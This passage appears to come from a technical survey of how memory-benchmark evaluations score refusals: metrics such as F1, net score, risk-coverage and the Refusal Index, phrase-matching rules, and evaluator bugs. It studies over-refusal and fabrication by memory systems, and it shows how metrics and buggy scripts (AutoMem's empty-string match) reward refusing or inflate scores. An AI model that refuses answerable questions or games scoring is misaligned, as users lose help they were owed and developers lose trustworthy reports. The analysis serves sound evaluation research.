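Kyrkewood describes a real method that behaves much like the useless program that declines every question. The experiment compared ways of fitting a long conversation into about 4,000 tokens. The simplest was truncation, which kept the first session and the most recent text and discarded the rest. It answered only 17% of the answerable questions correctly, but scored between 72% and 86% on each conversation's adversarial questions, because the remaining text usually contained nothing that could prompt a wrong answer. Kyrkewood excluded the adversarial category because the category's scoring rule "rewards content removal".

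This is a good argument against adding the two kinds of question into one total, but a poor one for leaving out the adversarial result. Counting Kyrkewood's adversarial questions raises truncation's score from 17.1% to 30.5%, even though the method discards most of the conversation. Reported separately, scores of 17% on answerable questions and roughly 77% on adversarial ones would not mislead anyone into choosing truncation. An reports both kinds of score for truncation on LongMemEval and dismisses its high refusal score as "degenerate" because the method answers almost nothing.

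On the 1,540 answerable questions, a program loses no points for never refusing, no matter how often it makes up answers when the record doesn't contain them. Nobody proposes to stop reporting answer accuracy for that reason, and the perfect refusal score of a program that always refuses is no better a reason to stop reporting refusal accuracy.

### What a needless refusal costs the user

If a memory system keeps saying that it has no record of things users have told it, they have to repeat themselves or search their old conversations by hand, and they may reasonably stop using it. A needless refusal can also mislead. If a user once mentioned a penicillin allergy, the reply "you haven't told me about any allergies" is false, and the user may believe it.

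These penalties can change which system is better. In the earlier example, the cautious System B refused 308 answerable questions. If a wrong answer loses one point, B still scores higher than System A until the penalty for each needless refusal reaches about 1.16 points. That penalty seems too high for a forgotten film title, but it could be right for the allergy.

The papers that drop the adversarial questions cite scoring and precedent, not the risk that needless refusals drive people away. Wei Xing warns that confidence thresholds would spoil a chatbot for its users, but that is a prediction. There is firmer evidence that over-refusals happen. Shu and colleagues examined 100 of REMem's errors on LoCoMo and found that 18% were refusals even though the system had retrieved the evidence. Graphiti, the open-source version of Zep, did far worse in their tests, declining more than a third of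 the answerable questions.

Yet the usual score on the 1,540 questions doesn't distinguish over-refusals from wrong answers, because both earn zero. Anyone worried about over-refusal should want it counted separately. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* partly does this by sorting results into good answers, wrong answers, unknowns and retrieval failures. But a developer who tracks only over-refusals can eliminate them by telling the model never to refuse, and will need unanswerable questions to see the effect.

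### What a 1,540-question leaderboard leaves out

Two systems can get similar scores on answerable questions and behave very differently when the record has no answer. When Li, Guo and colleagues supplied whole conversations, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each scored about 70% on the answerable questions. On the adversarial ones, GPT-4.1 scored 37% and Gemini 66%, a difference of roughly 127 questions out of 446. Even a score as high as MemMachine's 91.69% on the 1,540 answerable questions doesn't show how often a system fabricates answers. *Synthius-Mem* (2026) points out that MemMachine's result comes with no adversarial score, though the paper has an interest in the comparison because it reports 99.55% on adversarial questions for its own system.

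It is also hard to tell whether a new system has become better at finding answers or just more willing to give them. In a check of 240 questions, Li, Yang and colleagues found that the evidence supported QEMem's responses better than those of two rivals, and that QEMem refused less often. Every question was answerable, so refusing less could only help, but it might have been a fault if some questions had been unanswerable.

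The omission matters particularly for QEMem because one of its main steps is to judge whether it has enough evidence. If a language model judges that something is missing, the system searches again. It stops and writes an answer when the model judges the evidence sufficient, when a search finds no new passages or when the search budget runs out. With Opus 4.5, the system searched again on 21% of the questions that were missing some of the annotated evidence, compared with 7% of those that had all of it. The check therefore responds to missing evidence, but it failed to trigger another search in nearly four in five of the incomplete cases. Some of those questions may have been answerable from partial evidence. For an unanswerable question the evidence is always missing, so the 446 excluded questions would have directly tested whether the check can stop the system from making up an answer.

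Leaving out unanswerable questions can also hide an improvement. In *Route to Remember* (2026), two kinds of memory scored 46.9% and 46.4% across all five LoCoMo categories, and both failed on the adversarial questions. Adding a step that verified answers and regenerated them where necessary raised the adversarial score to 73.1% and produced the best overall result, 60.4%. The paper attributes that lead to the recovered refusals, which a ranking on answerable questions alone would not count.

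## The case for scoring answers and refusals together

People who want to score answers and refusals together argue that answer accuracy and refusal accuracy each mean little without the other. But if one system has higher answer accuracy and another has higher refusal accuracy, readers can't tell from those two measures alone which system is better, so researchers have proposed several ways to combine them.

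### Refusal precision, recall and F1

One approach treats refusing as a detection task in which the system has to pick out the unanswerable questions. F1 is the harmonic mean of refusal precision and refusal recall (the other name for refusal accuracy):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2D / (2D + C + E),

where D is the number of correct refusals, C the over-refusals and E the fabrications on unanswerable questions. The invented system in the table of outcomes had 300, 200 and 146 of these, so its F1 is 600/946, or 63%. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts. System A, the bold one of the two hypothetical systems compared earlier, never refuses needlessly but catches only 10% of the unanswerable questions. Its F1 is 18%, whereas an ordinary average of precision and recall would be 55%.

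The F1 formula does not depend on whether a system's answers to answerable questions are correct. The cautious System B has an F1 of 69%, and would still have 69% if all 1,232 of its definite answers to those questions were wrong. A program that refuses every question is useless, but it gets 37% on LoCoMo's mix of questions, twice the score of System A, which answers 1,232 questions correctly. On a test where half the questions are unanswerable, the same program would get 67%.

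F1 also sets an odd cut-off for when to refuse, because the cut-off depends on the system's own score and not on how much harm a wrong answer would do. One more refusal raises the score whenever the chance that the question is unanswerable is more than half the current F1. The system at 63% would therefore gain by refusing any question with more than a 32% chance of being unanswerable.

SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions on which OpenAI compared two of its models, has a different F-score, which counts correct answers. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, give its formula as 2*c*/(2 − *r*), where *c* is the share of all questions answered correctly and *r* is the share refused. This is the harmonic mean of *c* and the share of attempted answers that were correct. With 24% correct and 1% refused, o4-mini scores 24%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini,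 with 22% correct and 52% refused, scores 30%, so it ranks above o4-mini despite answering fewer questions correctly.

But this score still rewards a lot of guessing. An extra guess raises the F-score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score, a threshold of about 15% for the newer model. Even a nearly perfect model would gain by answering whenever it was more than 50% likely to be right, so the F-score is a poor guide for an assistant that recalls medicine doses.

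### Weighted sums

A weighted sum lets a tester decide how much each kind of question should count. Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, use one to test systems that answer from a collection of documents. Their joint score is

0.7 × correctness + 0.3 × acceptable ratio,

where correctness is measured on answerable questions and the acceptable ratio is the share of unanswerable requests that get an acceptable response. The acceptable ratio is broader than refusal accuracy. It covers six kinds of request, including unsafe ones and ones too vague to answer, and a system can earn credit on a vague request by asking what the user meant. The kind closest to an unanswerable question is the "out-of-database" request. To make these, a program writes questions from recent news articles, searches the document collection for related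 passages and has a language model check that none of them contains the answer.

Putting answer accuracy and refusal accuracy into the formula gives System A a score of 59 and System B a score of 76. System A scores higher only if answer accuracy gets more than eight-ninths of the weight. Real results can be much closer. The table below applies two sets of weights to scores that Li, Guo and colleagues measured for GPT-4o on LoCoMo. The bottom row adds a program that always refuses.

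| What GPT-4o read | Answerable | Adversarial | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memories from Mem0 | about 65 | 30.5 | 55 | 48 |
| Five passages from an embedding search | about 41 | 59.7 | 47 | 50 |
| Nothing (a program that always refuses) | 0 | 100 | 30 | 50 |

With a weight of 0.7 on answerable questions and 0.3 on unanswerable ones, Mem0 wins by eight points. With equal weights, it comes last, behind a program that refuses every question. Mem0 and the embedding search switch places when the weight on answerable questions falls below about 0.55, and the test results can't show which weighting is right. Peng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that no universal weight exists and that users should set their own.

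Testers who report a plain total over all questions are still using weights, set by the number of questions of each kind. The weights for answerable and unanswerable questions are about 0.78 and 0.22 in LoCoMo, and 0.94 and 0.06 in LongMemEval. A deliberate guess about users' needs is a better basis for weights than the number of questions of each kind that the benchmark's makers happened to write.

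The component of a joint score with the smaller weight can still determine how systems rank if they differ mostly on that component. Peng and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved correctness by 0.4% and the acceptable ratio by 10.4%. If those are percentage points, the joint score rises by 3.4 points, of which 3.1 come from the acceptable ratio, the component with the smaller weight.

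A harmonic mean of answer accuracy and refusal accuracy would at least give zero to a program that always refuses and to one that never refuses. It also weights the two implicitly, because a one-point gain in the lower accuracy raises the score more than a one-point gain in the higher one.

### Subtracting for wrong answers

A weighted sum still rewards guessing on answerable questions. Scores that subtract points for wrong answers are meant to prevent this. The best-known current example is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models.

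Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. A second model then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. (If the reference answer is 24.8, a reply of 25 counts as partially correct.) The index is

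100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*),

where *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. It runs from −100 to 100. This is the earlier penalty rule with *k* = 1.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 60% does not mean that 60% of the model's answers are invented.

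In October 2026 the company replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions are not comparable, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The index is now called the net score. At the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Carbon with 11%.

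The formulas make it possible to fill in some of the figures that this summary omits. Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68% and net score of 46 mean that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Those wrong answers were about 69% of the questions it failed to get right, so its hallucination rate was about 69% even though it got more than two-thirds of the test right. Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% correctly and fewer than 5% wrongly. Changing the penalty changes which of the two is ahead:

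| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | about 2 | about 45 |

Fable leads only when the penalty is below about 0.5. It may be the better choice for someone who can easily check answers, since it gets more questions right, but Carbon looks much safer for someone who can't.

A model can become more cautious without becoming less accurate. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported that the improvement did not reduce right answers. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, second on accuracy behind Claude Fable 5.2.

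The hallucination rate alone is a bad way to rank models. A model that answered 2,999 of the 3,000 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the last one would have a hallucination rate of 100%, while one that refused them all would have 0%. Argon's 4% needs the same caution because the model must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, or it would have been among the top three on net score. Each model's rate also covers a different set of questions, since a model that answers more of them correctly is left with harder ones.

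The net score deals with these cases better, but it gives zero to a model that refuses everything. Jackson and colleagues point out that this would have put such a model fourth of the 36 they tested in 2025, when only three scored above zero. The current leaders score far above zero. Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index has the same problem, because it uses accuracy and the hallucination rate in place of the net score. Accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. A model that refused every question would get 5 of these 15 points. A model with GPT-5's results on the 2025 test, 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate, would get 4.9.

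AA-Omniscience can't rank memory systems. The models get no documents or search tool, so the test covers only what they learned in training. All of its questions have answers, so a refusal can avoid a penalty but is never the correct response. A model that declines tax-law questions it would get wrong may still attribute Melanie's charity race to Caroline when given the passage about the race. The scoring rule can still be applied to memory systems. On the LoCoMo-sized test, with one point off for each wrong answer, System A has a net score of 26 and System B has 44.

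### Risk-coverage curves

Systems A and B may differ only in how cautious they are. A gives a definite answer to 98% of the questions on that test, and 37% of those answers are wrong. B answers 64%, and 16% of its answers are wrong. If A held back its least certain answers until it answered only 64%, it might make more or fewer mistakes than B. Neither F1 nor a net score can show which, because each measures a system at a single level of caution.

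A risk-coverage curve shows all the levels at once. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. To draw the curve, the tester needs a confidence value for every response and sorts the responses from most to least confident. The tester then lowers the confidence threshold one question at a time, and each step adds a point to the curve. The five questions below are invented, and the system's record has no answer to the third.

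| Question | Confidence | Response | Coverage so far | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does my sister's flight land? | 95% | Right | 20% | 0% |
| Which film did Tom recommend? | 90% | Right | 40% | 0% |
| What did I pay for the blue bicycle? | 70% | Fabricated | 60% | 33% |
| What is my dentist's name? | 60% | Right | 80% | 25% |
| When did I last service the car? | 40% | Wrong | 100% | 40% |

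With a threshold of 80%, the system would answer two questions correctly but refuse to give the dentist's name, even though it has the right answer. With a threshold of 50%, it would answer four questions but make up a price for the bicycle. No threshold gets both the dentist and bicycle questions right, because the system assigns higher confidence to the made-up price than to the dentist's name.

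Unanswerable questions fit on the same risk-coverage curve as answerable ones because any definite answer to them is an error. They make up 22% of the full LoCoMo file, so even a system that could correctly answer every answerable question and identify every unanswerable one could reach only 78% coverage without an error. To go further, it would have to fabricate answers, and at full coverage its risk would be 22%.

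Testers often reduce the curve to one number by averaging the risk over all levels of coverage. In the example this average is 20%. The same three right and two wrong responses would give 13% if the system had been most confident about the right ones, and 40% on average if its confidence had been random. The average is less useful to a buyer than the curve, because it includes levels of coverage that nobody would choose. Two curves can also cross, with one system making fewer errors when it answers half the questions and the other when it answers nearly all of them. A company that has decided how many questions its assistant must answer needs only the part of the curve at that level of coverage.

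Confidence values are hard to obtain in practice because many memory systems return only text. A tester then has to ask the model how sure it is, or repeat each question many times and count the refusals. These methods can give different curves for the same system. The values need not be accurate probabilities. Halving all five in the example would leave the curve unchanged, because only their order matters.

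### The Refusal Index

Pan and colleagues wanted a measure that also depends on order but needs no confidence values. Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between the probability that a model refuses a question and the probability that it would get the question wrong. If we asked a model each question many times, we could rank the questions by how often it refuses them, and again by how often it is wrong when it has to answer. The index is 1 if the two rankings are in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. A model that mostly refused the questions it would get right would have a negative score.

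Asking every question many times is expensive, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index from two passes:

1. The model goes through the test and may refuse. The tester marks each response as correct, incorrect or refused.
2. The tester asks the refused questions again with a prompt that no longer allows refusal, and marks these answers too.

Every question now belongs to one of four groups, according to whether the model refused it and whether its answer, voluntary or forced, was right. The estimate assumes that each question has a hidden tendency toward refusal and a hidden tendency toward error, which together follow a two-dimensional bell curve. The model refuses when the first tendency passes a cut-off and errs when the second passes another. The overall refusal and error rates fix the two cut-offs. A program then finds the correlation ρ that makes the four counts most likely and converts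 it to a rank correlation:

Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions and gets 15 wrong. It refuses the other 50 and, when forced to answer them, gets 35 wrong. If refusals and errors were unrelated, about 25 of the forced answers would be wrong. The 35 errors give ρ = 0.59 and a Refusal Index of 0.57, similar to many of the scores Pan and colleagues report.

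They tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on five datasets. SimpleQA and PreciseWikiQA, a set of questions generated from Wikipedia, test knowledge from training. The other three, from the FaithEval benchmark, supply a text that is misleading, contradicts itself or doesn't contain the answer. To check the two-pass estimate, they asked each SimpleQA question 100 times and measured how well the frequency of refusals separated right answers from wrong ones. Across models, that measure had an 85% correlation with the Refusal Index.

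The main claim for the Refusal Index is that it stays the same when a model becomes more or less cautious. Pan and colleagues ran the models on SimpleQA with four prompts that encouraged refusal to different degrees. For five models, they report the gap between the most and least cautious runs as a share of each score's average. On average, the refusal rate rose by 98% and SimpleQA's F-score fell by 54%, while the Refusal Index rose by only 7%. The 7% understates how much the index changed, because rises in some models partly cancel out falls in others. The index rose by 42% for Gemma-3-12B and fell by 19% for one of the Qwen models. Ignoring direction, it changed by about 18% on average, a third of the change in the F-score.

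The evidence that the Refusal Index ranks models consistently is weaker. Across eight test settings, its rankings had an agreement of 0.47, where 1 means identical rankings, compared with 0.87 for plain accuracy and 0.90 for the F-score. It ranked the models more consistently than those scores only after Pan and colleagues statistically removed the effects of accuracy and refusal rate from every score. They argue that the other scores look consistent mostly because they track those two rates. That is a fair reason to think the index measures something separate, but a developer who uses it to choose models should expect the rankings to change from test to test.

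Prompting models to be more cautious made their remaining answers more accurate but did little to improve their choice of which questions to refuse. Models also scored lower when the supplied text did not settle the question. The five models in this comparison had an average index of 0.48 on PreciseWikiQA, 0.32 when the text lacked the answer and 0.24 when it contradicted itself. Mistral-Large was an exception, scoring 0.50 on PreciseWikiQA and 0.52 when the text lacked the answer.

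That comparison isn't quite like for like, for a reason that seriously limits the index's use in memory tests. A forced answer to an unanswerable question is always wrong, so in a set of only such questions, every question has the same error probability and they can't be ranked by it. Pan and colleagues therefore had to mix the two sets of unsettled questions with an equal number from PreciseWikiQA. For the same reason, the index can't replace refusal accuracy on LoCoMo's 446 adversarial questions, although a tester could compute it for the whole file. It also can't be computed for a system that never refuses.

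The Refusal Index leaves out how often a model refuses, so it can't show how many wrong answers a user will get. The model in the example refused half the questions and gave 15 wrong answers. A version that refused only 10 questions, including 9 it would have got wrong, would give 41 wrong answers and have about the same Refusal Index.

In a memory system, the index would also credit the model for refusing when the search failed to find the answer. In the earlier flight example, where the search missed the relevant passage, ordinary scoring counts the model's refusal as an over-refusal. In the second pass, the model would have to guess the arrival time and would almost certainly be wrong, so its refusal would count in its favor. The index is therefore useful for judging the reading model separately from the search, but it would be misleading as a grade for the whole system.

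### One figure or several

Critics can object that a combined score hides a value judgment. F1, for example, counts an over-refusal and a fabrication as equally bad. Few people would accept that for questions about a penicillin allergy, where an invented answer could do far more harm than a refusal, or far less if "no record" leads a doctor to prescribe the drug. A net score with a penalty of 1 also contains a judgment, as do weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Even the Refusal Index, which has no penalties or weights, rests on the judgment that the number of wrong answers is irrelevant.

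The usual reply is to publish the component scores alongside the combined score. Artificial Analysis does this with accuracy and the hallucination rate, which made it possible to calculate that Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon swap ranks when the penalty changes. For a memory test, the five counts in the table of outcomes are enough to recalculate refusal F1, a weighted sum or a net score with any penalty. A hospital and a film-recommendation service could then use the same published results to rank the systems differently.

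The reply works for readers who do the arithmetic. But developers are more likely to tune their systems to whichever score determines leaderboard rank, as Kalai and colleagues argue they already do with accuracy, so the choice of headline score still matters when all the counts are public. Readers also can't compute a risk-coverage curve or a Refusal Index from the five counts. For those, testers have to save a confidence value with every response or ask the system the refused questions again.

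## Detecting refusals by matching phrases

To compute any of these scores, a tester must first decide which responses are refusals. The simplest method is phrase matching, which counts a response as a refusal if it contains one of a fixed list of strings. LoCoMo's scoring code does this for adversarial questions. It converts the response to lower case and scores it 1 if it contains "no information available" or "not mentioned", and 0 otherwise. Kyrkewood mentions only the first string, but Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeMem*, used the second. They told their memory system to reply "Not mentioned in the conversation" when the evidence was insufficient, which scores 1.

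A phrase-matching rule takes very little computation and always gives the same response the same score. Anyone who doubts a result can check the responses against the two strings by hand. EvalScope applies LoCoMo's rule and does not use a model judge.

But the code ignores the question and the rest of the response, so it misses refusals with other wording and accepts wrong answers that happen to contain one of the strings.

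### Refusals it misses and fabrications it accepts

One of LongMemEval's unanswerable questions is "What did I bake for my uncle's birthday party?" The user in the record had made a lemon blueberry cake for a niece's party and never mentioned baking for an uncle. Hindsight, Vectorize's memory software, replied that it had no record of the user baking for an uncle's party, then described the niece's cake. LongMemEval's model judge accepted the response, but LoCoMo's rule would have given it zero.

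The rule would even reject LongMemEval's expected answer, which begins "You did not mention this information", because it contains "not mention" instead of "not mentioned". The table applies LoCoMo's rule to these and other responses to unanswerable questions.

| Response | Origin | Score under LoCoMo's rule | Score it deserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not mentioned in the conversation." | Prompt used by Cui and colleagues | 1 | 1 |
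| "You lead a team of 5 engineers…" | Real response published by Vectorize | 0 | 0 |
| "I do not have a record of you baking…" | Real response from Hindsight | 0 | 1 |
| "You did not mention this information…" | LongMemEval's expected answer | 0 | 1 |
| "No information is available about that." | Invented | 0 | 1 |
| "The date was not mentioned, but Caroline's charity race was for mental health." | Invented | 1 | 0 |

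In the fifth row, the word "is" turns a pass into a fail. In the last row, "not mentioned" refers to the date, while the rest of the sentence credits Caroline with Melanie's race.

A longer list would catch more refusals. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) uses twelve phrases, chosen after reading models' responses, including "Unanswerable", "I don't know", "IDK" and "Unknown". The list includes neither of LoCoMo's strings, so the two lists could give the same system very different scores. Each extra phrase also adds accidental matches when responses are long. For example, a made-up story could contain "unknown" because it mentions an unknown artist, or "no answer" because it describes a phone call.

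### Agreement with human labels

Some of the best evidence on how often phrase matching fails comes from safety refusals, where a model declines a harmful request. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, two annotators labeled 200 responses from 32 models and agreed on 90.5% of them. Matching against a list of 31 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", gave the same label as the human consensus on 77.5%. Of the responses it flagged, 93% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. Phrase matching would therefore give a refusal rate of about 29%, compared with 47% from the human labels.

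*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) deals with missing knowledge, so it is closer to the situation of a memory system. Three annotators labeled 100 responses and were unanimous on 93, so people can usually agree on which responses are refusals. They counted a response as an answer if it gave any concrete answer, however much the model hedged. A phrase list could easily mistake these hedged answers for refusals, because hedges and refusals often use similar phrases.

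Models word refusals differently, so phrase matching can miss more refusals from some systems than from others, which does more damage than missing them equally. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), researchers altered models' internal activity in several ways to make them refuse. The refusal rates were similar, but some versions gave terse expressions of confusion and others gave moral judgments or professional disclaimers.

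Differences in wording can even reverse a ranking. Suppose one system refuses 80% of unanswerable questions and another refuses 60%. If a phrase list matches 56% of the first system's refusals, as the 31-phrase list did in the biosecurity study, and 95% of the second's, they will score 45% and 57%, and the system that refuses less often will rank first.

The agreement rate in the biosecurity study is a reason to check a sample of responses by hand. It can't be used to correct a LoCoMo score, because the study did not test LoCoMo's two strings or the responses of memory systems.

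### Telling the system which words to use

A tester can avoid much of this trouble by putting the expected phrase in the prompt. To measure the effect, Cui and colleagues ran six published memory systems on LoCoMo's adversarial questions, all with GPT-4o mini, first using the prompts that the systems' makers had released and then adding one sentence to them. The added sentence told the model to reply "Not mentioned in the conversation" if the evidence did not contain the answer.

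| Memory system | Refusal score with the released prompt | Refusal score with the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| MemGAS | 23.7% | 74.8% |
| CompassMem | 18.0% | 79.3% |
| MemoryOS | 12.6% | 75.0% |
| SeCom | 12.4% | 75.0% |
| A-Mem | 2.9% | 84.7% |
| CAM | 1.6% | 39.0% |

A-Mem rose from fifth place to first, and MemGAS fell from first to fifth. Part of the increase must be real, because the added sentence both allows the model to refuse and supplies the wording. The released prompts had no instruction to refuse, and CompassMem's discouraged it. But phrase matching can't distinguish a system that has started refusing from one that was already refusing and has started using the expected phrases. The same doubt applies to the perfect adversarial score that *Omni-SimpleMem* reported after similar changes.

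Refusal scores based on phrases are therefore comparable only between systems with the same instruction, and even then the rest of the prompt can change the score. EdgeMem, built by Cui and colleagues, scored 93% with its own prompt, which asks for a short phrase, and 76% when they added the same refusal sentence to a more conversational prompt.

When the prompt dictates the refusal phrase, the tester can require an exact match. Cui and colleagues also scored EdgeMem under a stricter rule that accepted only the dictated sentence, with nothing before or after it. This rule would reject the hypothetical response that says a date was not mentioned and then fabricates an answer. EdgeMem got the same score under both rules, so no such response had inflated its result.

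Requiring a set refusal phrase also makes over-refusals easy to count. EdgeMem declined to answer 28% of the 1,540 answerable questions (about 431) and correctly refused about 411 adversarial ones, so only about half of its refusals were correct.

Models don't always follow an instruction to refuse in fixed wording. In the experiments for *sudoLLM* (2025), the prompts included a two-sentence message for models to use when declining unsafe requests, but the models produced many variations of it. Searching for "sorry" did not solve the problem, because it also flagged sympathetic replies. A response that began "I am sorry to hear about the discomfort you are feeling" and went on to give medical advice would have counted as a refusal.

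Fixed wording can also make a refusal less helpful. Hindsight's response reminded the user about the niece's cake, which may well have been the cake they were thinking of. "Not mentioned in the conversation" would pass LoCoMo's rule but leave out that reminder. Annotators for *SEAT* (2025) checked for this kind of difference and preferred "I do not know who wrote Harry Potter" to a bare "I don't know", because the longer reply shows that the model understood the question. The paper used human labels partly because string matching may not distinguish a genuine admission of ignorance from a generic refusal or vague speculation.

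### Scripts that read the wrong field

LoCoMo's scripts largely avoid the wording problem by making each adversarial question multiple-choice. The model chooses between a refusal, such as "Not mentioned in the conversation", and a tempting wrong answer. Because the refusal's wording is fixed, the scripts can recognize it by matching just two strings.

However, the scripts look for the tempting answer in the "answer" field, which 444 of the 446 questions lack, instead of in "adversarial_answer". Reading a missing field normally stops a Python program with an error, so anyone who runs the scripts on the full file has to change them first.

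*Add Gemini 2.5 support and robust answer key handling* (codelion, 2025), posted on the project's GitHub page, proposed a fix that lets the scripts read either field. With this fix, codelion reported adversarial scores of 95.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 33.2% for the smaller Flash-Lite. If the runs kept the multiple-choice format, Flash-Lite scored below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that it often chose the tempting answers.

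Another user replied with a score of 83.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. That user's scores on the answerable categories were also 8 to 17 points lower than codelion's, so the gap probably comes from a difference in setup and not from the refusal rule. Li, Guo and colleagues had measured 66% for the same model using their own procedure. A refusal score for LoCoMo means little unless the tester also publishes the prompt and the scoring code.

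The repair is safe under LoCoMo's rule, which never compares an adversarial response with the contents of either field. It would be harmful in a script that marks responses against a reference answer, because the script would count the tempting answer as correct. Some researchers seem to have made this mistake. *EvolveMem* (2026) includes a prompt for adversarial questions, with a warning that the question may swap people's names and an instruction to answer from the context anyway and "never 'not specified'". Asked what Caroline's charity race raised awareness for, a system that followed this instruction would answer "mental health" and score zero under LoCoMo's rule, so the prompt makes sense only if the scorer treats refusals as errors.

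*Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* treats "self-care is important" as the correct answer to an adversarial question and calls the adversarial category "a wordiness test rather than a refusal test". But *ATANT v1.1* lists the same phrase as the reference answer to an answerable question. This would happen if the adversarial question took one speaker's answer and attributed it to the other speaker.

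*ATANT v1.1* also describes a fault in a LoCoMo test script from Mem0's code. The script's matching function returns "false" whenever the reference answer is empty, without examining the response. A system therefore scores zero on 444 adversarial questions whether it refuses or fabricates. The paper proposes a five-line patch that would give credit for refusing when the reference answer is empty, but the patched script would still need a way to recognize a refusal.

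Mem0's published results leave out the adversarial category, so this fault mainly affects people who reuse the script on the full file. It does not affect scores computed with LoCoMo's own rule. However, *ATANT v1.1* concludes that the adversarial scores in the literature do not measure refusal.

### AutoMem's perfect score

The same empty field can also produce a perfect score. Jack Arturo, who created the memory software AutoMem, describes such a case in his post *We Found Bugs in Our Own Benchmarks (The Real Numbers Are Better)*. He had reported a score of 90.53% on LoCoMo. While building better test tools, the team discovered that its evaluator matched each response in the fifth category against an empty string. Every string contains the empty string, so every response passed and the category scored 100%.

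The team found a second bug in the temporal category. The evaluator searched the questions for dates, but the relevant dates were in the answers. Fixing this raised the temporal score from 22.2% to 92.06%.

For the fifth category, Arturo added GPT-4o as an optional judge. It accepted 427 of the 446 responses, or 95.74%, which brought the overall score to 1,739 of 1,986, or 87.56%. When the judge is switched off, AutoMem now reports the category as not scored. Arturo also warns that the judge's verdicts may change over time, because the name "gpt-4o" refers to whichever version OpenAI currently provides. Matching against the same phrases always gives the same verdict on a given response.

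Arturo blames the false 100% for inflating the old overall score, but it can explain only part of the drop. If the old score also covered all 1,986 questions, it represented about 1,798 correct responses, 59 more than in the new run. Replacing 446 passes with 427 accounts for 19 of these. The other 40 must have been lost on the answerable questions, where fixing the temporal bug should have helped. Either something else changed between the runs, or the old score covered a different set of questions.

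The corrected figures also weaken Arturo's claim that AutoMem beats CORE, a competing system, by about one percentage point. The claim compares CORE's score of 88.24% with the 89.27% that AutoMem scored on the answerable questions from two conversations. The counts for all ten conversations imply that AutoMem got 1,312 of the 1,540 answerable questions right, or about 85%.

It is also unclear what the 95.74% measures. Arturo calls the fifth category "complex reasoning" and says its questions require inference across the whole conversation. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* found that LoCoMo's paper and code number the first four categories differently but both use the fifth for adversarial questions, so the inconsistent numbering can't explain Arturo's description.

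According to the post, the judge assessed whether each response was reasonable. The post doesn't include the judge's instructions, so the score of 95.74% could come from a system that almost always refuses or one that almost always fabricates. If the instructions explained that the questions were unanswerable, the score may reflect excellent refusal accuracy. But if they presented the questions as tests of reasoning, the judge could have accepted "mental health" as a reasonable answer about Caroline's race and rejected a refusal as unhelpful. Searching the 446 responses for a few common refusal phrases, then reading a sample of the rest, would show whether the system mostly refused or fabricated.

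## Judging refusals with a language model, and in grades

A language model can recognize a refusal whatever its wording, which a phrase list can't. The tester gives this model judge the response and instructions, and the judge returns a verdict. The verdict can be either pass/fail or a grade on several levels, whether the judge is a model or a person.

### What the judge receives

LongMemEval judges responses to its 30 abstention questions with a special prompt, which An reproduces in full. The judge receives the question, an explanation of why the record does not answer it, and the response, and must answer yes if the response correctly identifies the question as unanswerable. The response can do this by saying that the information is incomplete, or by offering other information while making clear that the requested information is missing.

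One of the 30 questions is "How many Italian restaurants have I tried in my city?" Its explanation is that the user mentioned trying Korean restaurants but not Italian ones. Hindsight, the software that brought up the niece's cake, replied that it had no information about Italian restaurants, then added that "you have mentioned trying four different Korean restaurants". The judge accepted this response but gave a reason that covers only the first half. Four is correct, because the user gave that number on May 26, six days after mentioning three. But the explanation contains no number, so the judge would probably also have accepted a response with the wrong number, such as nine.

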